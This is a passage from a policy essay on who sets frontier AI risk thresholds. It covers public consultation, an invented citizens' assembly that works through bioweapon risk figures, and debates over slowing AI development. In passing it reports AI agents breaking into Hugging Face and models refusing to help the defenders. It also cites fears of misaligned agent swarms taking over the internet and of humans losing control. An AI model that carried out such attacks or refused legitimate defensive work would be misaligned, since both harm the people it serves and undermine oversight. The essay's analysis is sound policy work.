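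Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. The registry suits uncertainty because people who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell each other how they would respond to it.

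A company could file an impressive plan and ignore it when it was needed. Mengesha suggests making companies post a bond that they would lose by failing to act, though this would work only if the authority could prove that the agreed trigger had occurred. A rehearsal could be useful even without a bond. If Hugging Face and the American developers had practised responding to a break-in by AI agents, they might have discovered beforehand that the models would refuse to help.

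## Who has a say in setting AI thresholds?

Mengesha's registry would give outsiders a role in responding to an AI disaster, but they have had much less say in how high a risk of disaster is acceptable.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to explain "how, if at all" it involves governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing its models' risks and the adequacy of its safety framework, so a company that involves none of them could keep the promise by saying so.

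Another clause covers the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. Companies should define these with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they decided on them. This clause doesn't mention the public.

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Ministers would then have taken over part of the decision from companies. The French summit ended without shared thresholds, and companies continued to set their own.

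### Outsiders may check the limit but not choose it

Stelling and colleagues checked whether each of the twelve frameworks included a structured way to seek public input on the company's risk tolerance and conditions under which regulators must have a say. Eleven companies scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that it draws on research and on information shared through industry forums, though this does not amount to consulting anyone.

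The same companies scored higher on outside auditing, where G42 received 90% and Anthropic 75%. Several are therefore willing to let outsiders check their work, but none has a process for outsiders to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

SaferAI's own scoring gave companies little reason to change this. The consultation criterion is worth less than 1% of the total marks, so even excellent public consultation would hardly have raised a company's ranking.

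Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties, rather than the companies, should set the thresholds. A third party could be a regulator or a committee of scientists, so these experts weren't necessarily asking for a public vote.

### Who took part in writing the rules?

Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 participants, including AI developers, academics and civil society groups, commented on successive drafts. They could argue for or against a duty, but the experts chose the wording. The finished Code requires a company to state how much risk it accepts, but lets the company set the amount. A campaign group could therefore help secure a duty to publish a limit without having any say in what that limit is.

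In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. They published a draft report, took public comments on it and finished it in June 2025. Legislators drew on the report for SB 53, which they passed that September. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the same year, and the bill's sponsors agreed on amendments with the governor before she signed it.

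Elected politicians made these decisions, so the state laws have a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than any company's framework. But California's legislators decided how many deaths make a catastrophe without deciding how small the chance of one has to be.

### What have companies asked the public?

AI companies have consulted the public about things other than thresholds, sometimes on a large scale. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes the exercises that began in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* cover two later ones.

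| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | How to deal with harassment in virtual reality |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project) | About 1,000 Americans | What principles a chatbot should follow |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | How a company could collect public views on the use of AI |
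| Meta's Community Forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should treat users and their data |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | How its models should behave |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 (Meta and five other companies) | 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents |

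The Americans in the Anthropic experiment had the most direct influence on a model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles, and for this experiment it trained one on principles that members of the public had supplied. According to Landemore, the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the one trained on Anthropic's own list. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

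OpenAI's grants paid teams to build prototypes for consulting people, so the public decided nothing at that stage. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI could have done with its reach. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI compared people's answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in some of the places where they did not, choosing those changes itself.

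Meta's forums were more deliberative. Participants discussed the issues in small groups, using methods that governments have used for citizens' panels. According to Democracy Technologies, the questions for one forum on generative AI were about the principles that should guide chatbots when they give advice or help people deal with each other.

These exercises all concerned a model's behavior, not capability or risk thresholds, which determine when a company has to strengthen its safeguards. The two are easy to confuse because a rule that a chatbot must refuse to help with weapons sounds like a safety limit.

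The forum on agents came closest to discussing limits. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a related consultation, whose organiser wanted to learn what "leeway and limits" agents should have when they act for a user. A participant might say that an agent should ask before it spends money. That answer would help a company design a product, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release a model that could find security flaws in a hospital's computers.

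Three of the six companies behind that forum, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, were among the eleven that scored zero for consulting anyone about their risk tolerance, although they evidently knew how to organise a consultation. One possible explanation is that people can talk about chatbots from experience, whereas few have any experience of catastrophic risk. Another, less flattering to the companies, is that advice on how a chatbot should behave has little effect on their business, while a public limit on risk could delay a product.

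### How much AI risk would people accept?

Most opinion polls on AI don't ask how much risk people would accept. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of people's preferences on regulation, had respondents rate on a seven-point scale whether AI was an opportunity or a risk, and how predictable its consequences were. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll report from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, found that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. These answers show how much risk people perceive, but a person who expects a 60% chance of harm might tolerate 1% or none.

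AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. The pollsters recruited people through online panels that anyone could join, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question. The general preference therefore seems solid, though the exact figures are less certain.

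An Australian survey came much closer to asking for a risk tolerance. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers of 933 people:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

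The aviation answer is hard to turn into a limit. The risk of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million, but a flight lasts a few hours and carries a few hundred people, while a model may serve hundreds of millions of people for a year or more. Somebody would have to decide what counts as one flight for a model. Airline crashes kill about 150 people a year, so the headline figure of a risk 4,000 times as great means 600,000 deaths a year, which Noetel compares to five airliners crashing every day. This seems to be an average, and averaging makes a small chance of an enormous catastrophe look like a steady run of crashes, as Kaplan and Garrick warned.

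The answer about 1% is more useful because it combines a probability, a severity and a benefit. A British safety inspector would probably refuse the 1% risk too, though refusing so small a risk for so large a reward may look timid. If the risk ran over the 75 years to 2100, it would be about 1 in 7,500 a year. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is only slightly looser, at 1 in 5,000 a year, and an AI catastrophe could kill far more than 50.

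Still, half is not a clear majority, and people answering a survey have little time to think. Their answers might change if they first heard about the possible harms of a ten-year delay, such as new medicines arriving later for people who are already ill.

According to Noetel, expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. These estimates are too weak to show either that AI already exceeds the limit implied by the public's answers or that its risk is acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside AI laboratories who give a 10% chance of disaster may only be expressing enormous uncertainty. It adds that almost nobody would tolerate that figure from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

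### Should the public set the limit?

The best reason for involving the public is that they would bear the risk. People can't opt out of a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, the way they can choose not to board a plane. HSE already sets a stricter limit for risks that other people impose. In AI, the companies that impose the risk also earn the revenue, and their executives decide how much risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues add that the appetite for risk differs between industries, institutions and countries, so a company can't assume that its own is typical. Fiorino's normative reason for participation, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, applies especially strongly here.

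Tests also can't determine where the limit should be. If a model solves 70% of a set of laboratory problems, experts may be able to estimate how much it would help an attacker, but they can't conclude from that estimate that an added risk of 1 in 10,000 is tolerable and 1 in 1,000 is not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harms, and includes affected members of the public among the people who should work on this problem. Oddly, it lists only developers, researchers and risk specialists for the related problem of how to trade off competing objectives when deciding whether to release a model. Trading safety against other goods depends on values at least as much as defining acceptable risk does.

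Opponents of public involvement worry about secrecy. To explain exactly why a model is dangerous, a biologist might have to describe which steps in making a weapon usually go wrong, and a hundred members of the public can't all be trusted with that information. This is a good reason to keep the test questions from them, but they can still have a say in the limit, because people can discuss how many deaths and what probability they would accept without learning how to grow a virus.

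Most people find it hard to picture the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and a badly informed limit could be reckless or impossible to meet. But biologists and engineers have no training in deciding how much risk a society should accept. In the British workshops on the SPICE balloon, people without technical training asked sensible questions when they had time.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after designating it as Critical, which was too little time to convene a panel of citizens, let alone brief them. Anthropic has also rewritten its definition of one research threshold twice within a few months. But capability thresholds change quickly because models and tests do, while people's views on how many deaths are tolerable probably change much more slowly. A limit on harm could therefore stay in force for years while experts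 revise the tests used to apply it.

Companies might also consult the public just for show. A developer could hold a forum on how chatbots should talk to teenagers, then cite it as proof that the public had shaped its safety policy. Governments can do this too. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The organisers of any exercise on AI thresholds would need to say in advance who would act on the result and what would happen if they refused.

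Giving the public a say also raises the question of which countries' people to include. If Americans set a limit for an American company, people in Nigeria and Indonesia would live with a risk they had no part in accepting.

### Citizens' assemblies and a global consultation

Jack Stilgoe, one of the founders of responsible innovation, argued in *Science* in 2024 that AI has a democracy problem and that citizens' assemblies could help. In an assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Choosing by lot avoids the main weakness of the "GM Nation?" meetings, where people with strong opinions chose to attend. AI thresholds are a suitable subject for an assembly under the IRGC's rule that disputes about values call for the widest participation.

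Stilgoe's proposal is modest, since an assembly advises and leaves the decision to a government. Landemore wants something much larger, a worldwide process in three tiers that would lead to a global constitution for AI:

1. Within months, AI models would consult a very large number of people and produce an interim draft, showing where regions disagree.
2. Participants would deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
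3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it.

Landemore would start with the AI companies because of their reach. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and no government can contact that many people in a week. If time runs short, the world would at least have the interim draft. The constitution would have no legal force. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments still face consequences for ignoring it. She suggests that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips.

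Landemore raises several of the objections herself. The users of a few chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, and people who avoid AI because they distrust it would be missing from the first tier. The models could also distort what people tell them. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and tended to cover a narrower range than those of people worldwide. Because a handful of companies would control these models, they would be running a consultation about limits on themselves.

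The process also might not produce a threshold. One of Landemore's questions for the public is what AI should never be allowed to do, and many people would presumably answer that it should never help anyone make a biological weapon. A regulator could use that answer to choose which harms need a limit, but she still would not know whether safeguards that stop 95% of attempts are good enough.

### Citizens set the limit, experts test against it

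Another approach is for citizens to decide how much risk is acceptable and for experts to find out whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a government tries this with a citizens' assembly on biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. (The assembly and all its figures are invented, including the attack figures reused from earlier.) Without AI, the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year.

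Before the assembly meets, the government promises in writing that either the regulator will adopt the assembly's limit or a minister will explain to parliament why not. The government chooses 100 people by lot and asks them how much all AI models together may add to the yearly chance of an attack. The limit covers all models together because a separate limit for each would let the total risk rise with every release.

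During the hearings, which include no instructions for making weapons, the members learn what levels of risk other industries accept. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects such figures for buildings, bridges, aircraft and reactors. In American aviation guidance, for example, the tolerated frequency falls from about 1 in 1,000 flight-hours for the most frequent minor failures to less than 1 in a billion for catastrophic ones. They also hear from researchers who use AI to look for new medicines and would lose time if a model were withheld.

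**At the end**, each member writes down the greatest added risk they would accept.

| Greatest added chance per year | Members |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 |

The government takes the middle answer, 1 in 20,000. If members prefer limits closer to their own, that limit would beat any stricter one by at least 58 votes to 42 and any looser one by at least 73 to 27. The votes can't produce the kind of cycle that Arrow's theorem allows, because the members' preferences all follow a single scale. The average would be a worse choice. It is about 1 in 8,600, mostly because eight people would accept 1 in 1,000.

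**The experts then convert the limit into a test.** In the earlier example, five groups a year attempt an attack, and a model raises each group's chance of completing the laboratory work from 1% to 6%. Without safeguards, the model adds 1 in 2,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. This is ten times the assembly's limit, so the developer's classifiers must stop at least 90% of the groups.

That would be enough if there were only one such model. But suppose four companies each sell one, and each company's classifiers independently stop 90% of groups. The chance that all four stop a group that tries each model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%. About a third of the groups would get help from at least one model, and the added risk would be more than three times the limit. To stay within it, each company would have to stop about 97.4% of groups. No company could calculate this figure from its own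 framework, because it depends on how many competitors have similar models and how good their safeguards are.

Vetted testers check each model in private. If about 115 independent attempts to get past a company's classifiers all fail, the testers can be roughly 95% confident that the classifiers stop at least 97.4% of attempts like those. They publish the result and the main assumptions, but not the attempts.

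The assembly gives instructions for emergencies in advance. It might let the regulator suspend a model for 30 days as soon as testers find a breach, and require a public explanation afterwards. Two years later, a new assembly reviews whether officials kept to the limit and if it still seems right.

The procedure answers the worries about secrecy and speed fairly well, but it does less to address the problem that values and facts are harder to separate than the division of labour implies. If there could be anywhere from five to 50 groups a year, someone has to choose a figure. With 50 groups rather than five, even a single model's classifiers would have to stop 99% of them instead of 90%. An expert who picks five because it seems most likely has made the limit ten times looser in practice than one who picks 50 to be safe. The assembly should therefore also tell the experts how cautious to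 be, for instance by having them plan for the highest credible number.

Whoever writes the question also has power. Members of this assembly could not say they worried more about biased hiring systems than about viruses. Letting them add harms to the list would help, although some harms would then need a measure other than deaths.

The method would work least well for the danger that people lose control of AI systems, because nobody can break that danger into stages and count the attempts. An assembly could set a condition instead of a number. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Experts would then have to decide what counts as a demonstration, so they would still make much of the judgement. But the assembly could at least decide whether a company has to convince its own executives or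 a regulator.

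## Does frontier AI policy ask what the technology is for?

The invented citizens' assembly decided how much danger it would accept from AI models, but nobody asked its members whether they wanted more capable models, what for, or how soon. Frontier safety frameworks also omit these questions.

### What the frameworks take for granted

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each start with a model that the company intends to build. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, reviews the case for release or, in some situations, waits. It doesn't have to show that anyone needs the model, or that a less capable one wouldn't be enough.

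Companies mention benefits mainly as a reason for going ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Deciding whether the risk is worth taking requires evidence of both harms and benefits. Amodei's company tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but its policy doesn't require similar evidence that the model will cure diseases.

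A risk framework can still lead a company not to build something. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But that promise depends only on risk, so it would not stop a company from building a safe model for an unwelcome purpose.

Companies do refuse some purposes, but through their contracts and rules for customers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic would not let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure. Their objection to surveillance was about purpose, since a surveillance system would be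 more objectionable if it never malfunctioned. But Anthropic's refusal only limited what customers could do with its models and had no bearing on whether it should build the next one.

### Calls for a pause and a prohibition

People outside the companies have asked broader questions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, asks whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". This is a question about purpose, because even perfectly safe AI could automate those jobs. The letter also says that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

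The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that companies can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

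The first condition concerns risk, and the second concerns the right to decide. Because both must be met, the public could forbid a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. No company's framework gives the public that power. The statement doesn't explain how to tell whether either condition has been met. "Public buy-in" could mean a referendum or an opinion poll, in one country or in all of them.

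The statement doesn't address what superintelligence would be for, but some signatories did. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and preferred controllable tools that help people now. The computer scientist Stuart Russell read the statement more narrowly, as a demand for adequate safety measures. Harari's objection, unlike Russell's, would still stand if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

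The institute also published an American poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because someone could want regulation and still want their country to develop it first. The 64% is better evidence, but it shows what people think of an unsafe superintelligence, not whether they would want a safe one.

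### The employees' letter

AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

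The letter's main justification was risk. Its signatories feared that once AI automated AI research, capabilities could improve faster than people could understand or control them, and that competition prevented any one company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count that evening, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, so they were a small minority and probably more worried than most of their colleagues.

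Some of them also cared about who should decide. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wanted democratic processes rather than individual companies to set the pace. The letter contained no such demand and treated the goal of AI development as settled. One sentence begins "To realize AI's potential", and Nate Soares of MIRI objected that this assumed AI was good and merely needed extra care. He said a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Thezvi thought Soares was too harsh about the phrase but agreed that "potential upside" would have been better.

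In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws also called for companies to work out the pace among themselves, even though the lawmakers were elected to legislate. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, both of them risks. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

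Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

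In one case, self-improving AI, he did consider whether to go ahead. He wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all", though again because of the risk. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which is narrower than a say in whether companies build it, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the idea but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

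President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that superintelligence would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that the United States would encourage it, "not rein it in". He was therefore clearer than the company executives that AI was for growth and victory over rivals. China's *Global Times* also discussed aims, but accused Amodei of trying to protect American dominance.

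As an elected president, Trump has a better claim than Amodei to decide how fast AI should develop. But Americans voted for him for many reasons, and his election doesn't show that they wanted superintelligence.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's role on similar grounds. He believed Amodei was sincere but thought the plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise it whenever it became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the law requires them, and the threat of fines gives them power. He added that an evaluator whom a company has invited, and who earns perhaps a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk, may end up applying for a job there.

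### A permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 23 September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

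Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. A system qualifies if it could destroy or disempower humanity, or if it exceeds human performance "across most domains". Under the second definition, the bill would ban even a system that scientists had shown to be harmless. Its sponsors could justify that by arguing that people shouldn't create minds superior to their own, or that no proof of safety could be good enough. But they mostly argued from danger and loss of control, which is a stronger case for a ban that lasts only as long as the danger than for a permanent one.

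### Work that OpenAI stopped

Altman, meanwhile, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that AI development might have to slow to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, also on safety grounds.

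OpenAI stopped each time because of a risk, and it made the decisions itself. By contrast, the panel reviewing the SPICE balloon trial accepted that it was safe but still held it back, because the researchers had not properly discussed the technology's future uses with outsiders. GPT-6.1 Astra faced no such requirement, so better safeguards would be enough to release it.

### What has changed since October?

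Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a larger role for government. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants regulators to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release. A qualified public agency would set capability thresholds, and a model that exceeded them could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.

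This would move an important decision from companies to a public body, which answers part of Karpf's criticism. But the agency would still decide only whether a model was safe enough. OpenAI's proposal from the same day also based its limits on whether people could monitor and control a system.

In the essay, Amodei explains why he now asks how to build AI rather than whether to build it. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so the decision to build AI can't be made as if the chance of disaster were fixed. He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

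thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this belief about safety without defending it, or explaining how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to answer a simpler question: would an indefinite pause be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it? That would take away the argument about rivals. Amodei would then have to defend building powerful AI for its own benefits, which is close to what advocates of responsible innovation ask.

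Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a decision about pace, unlike OpenAI's pauses. He still described it as extra time for security and alignment, and as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment.

Critics thought the new proposals were too weak or doubted that Anthropic meant them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who said Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay recommended. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so an official review might merely give dangerous work "a stamp of approval".

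Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. This improves the prospects for some kind of AI bill, but Trump will still be able to veto it.

### What do the critics of risk framing want?

Four scholars had criticised AI policy's focus on risk well before these proposals. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reports that Stilgoe has complained that talk of AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", so that more ordinary problems are neglected.

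The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", that a purely technical programme can't deal with the dangers of advanced AI. They called for one that also studies the people and institutions around the technology. For example, a model that always obeyed its owner would be a technical success, but its owner might use it to gain power over everybody else.

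In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski argues that when lawmakers treat AI harms as risks, they tend to fix a technology so that people can use it, and forget that sometimes nobody should use it. They also deal poorly with harms that are hard to measure, and can pass off a policy choice as a technical one. Risk regulation also does little to compensate people who are injured. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the fine wouldn't go to anyone the model had hurt. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with safety law, which would address the lack of compensation but not the other problems.

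### Does preventing catastrophe come first?

Safety researchers can answer that a catastrophe would end every other purpose, so preventing one has to come first. Häggström similarly argues that if the danger of extinction is real, work on it is essential, and he thinks critics who dismiss the danger seldom explain why. He also cites an experiment as evidence against Stilgoe's complaint, though he accepts that it isn't conclusive. In it, people who had learned about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on problems such as bias.

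The reply is a convincing case for working on safety, but it doesn't show that questions about purpose can wait. In an invented example, a general model would lead to ten new medicines and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, while a narrower tool would lead to eight and carry a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both would pass a risk limit of 1 in 500. Only someone who asks what the general model is for will notice that its two extra medicines account for 99% of its risk. Asking about purpose can therefore help prevent catastrophe.

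People can also build a purpose for technology into their definition of "catastrophe". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise an influential definition of existential risk that includes failing to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be a disaster, a conclusion few people would accept. The criticism has less force against company frameworks, which define catastrophe mostly by deaths and money, but it applies to anyone who argues that going without superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

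### Are harms easier to agree on than aims?

Another defence of risk framing is that people with different aims can still agree on what to avoid. "Pacing the Frontier" supports this. One OpenAI signatory looked forward to many superintelligences living alongside humanity, while another thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development. The two would probably not have agreed on a statement of what AI is for.

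But they agreed partly because the letter was vague. Thezvi, who admired it, thought the phrase "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous so it could cover both recent hacking incidents and human extinction. People also disagree about which harms count, as the dispute over discrimination and economic disruption shows. And if policymakers set aside the question of aims because agreement is difficult, companies will keep pursuing their own aims. Several have already announced plans to build superintelligence.

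Defenders also argue that a private company should not choose society's goals and should confine its framework to preventing harm. Critics would agree that a company should not choose society's goals, but would add that it chooses a goal whenever it decides what to train, so omitting purposes from the framework leaves the choice to executives and investors. Anthropic made a judgement about purpose when it refused to help with mass surveillance. That judgement was arguably right, but it overrode the wishes of a department answerable to an elected president.

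This argument supports having a public body consider purposes, and Amodei has suggested a partial precedent. He wants AI safety rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. Drug regulators also require evidence that a medicine works, but he has not applied that requirement to AI. An agency could not check every use of a general-purpose model, but it could ask the developer for evidence of the main promised benefits before allowing the model past a threshold.
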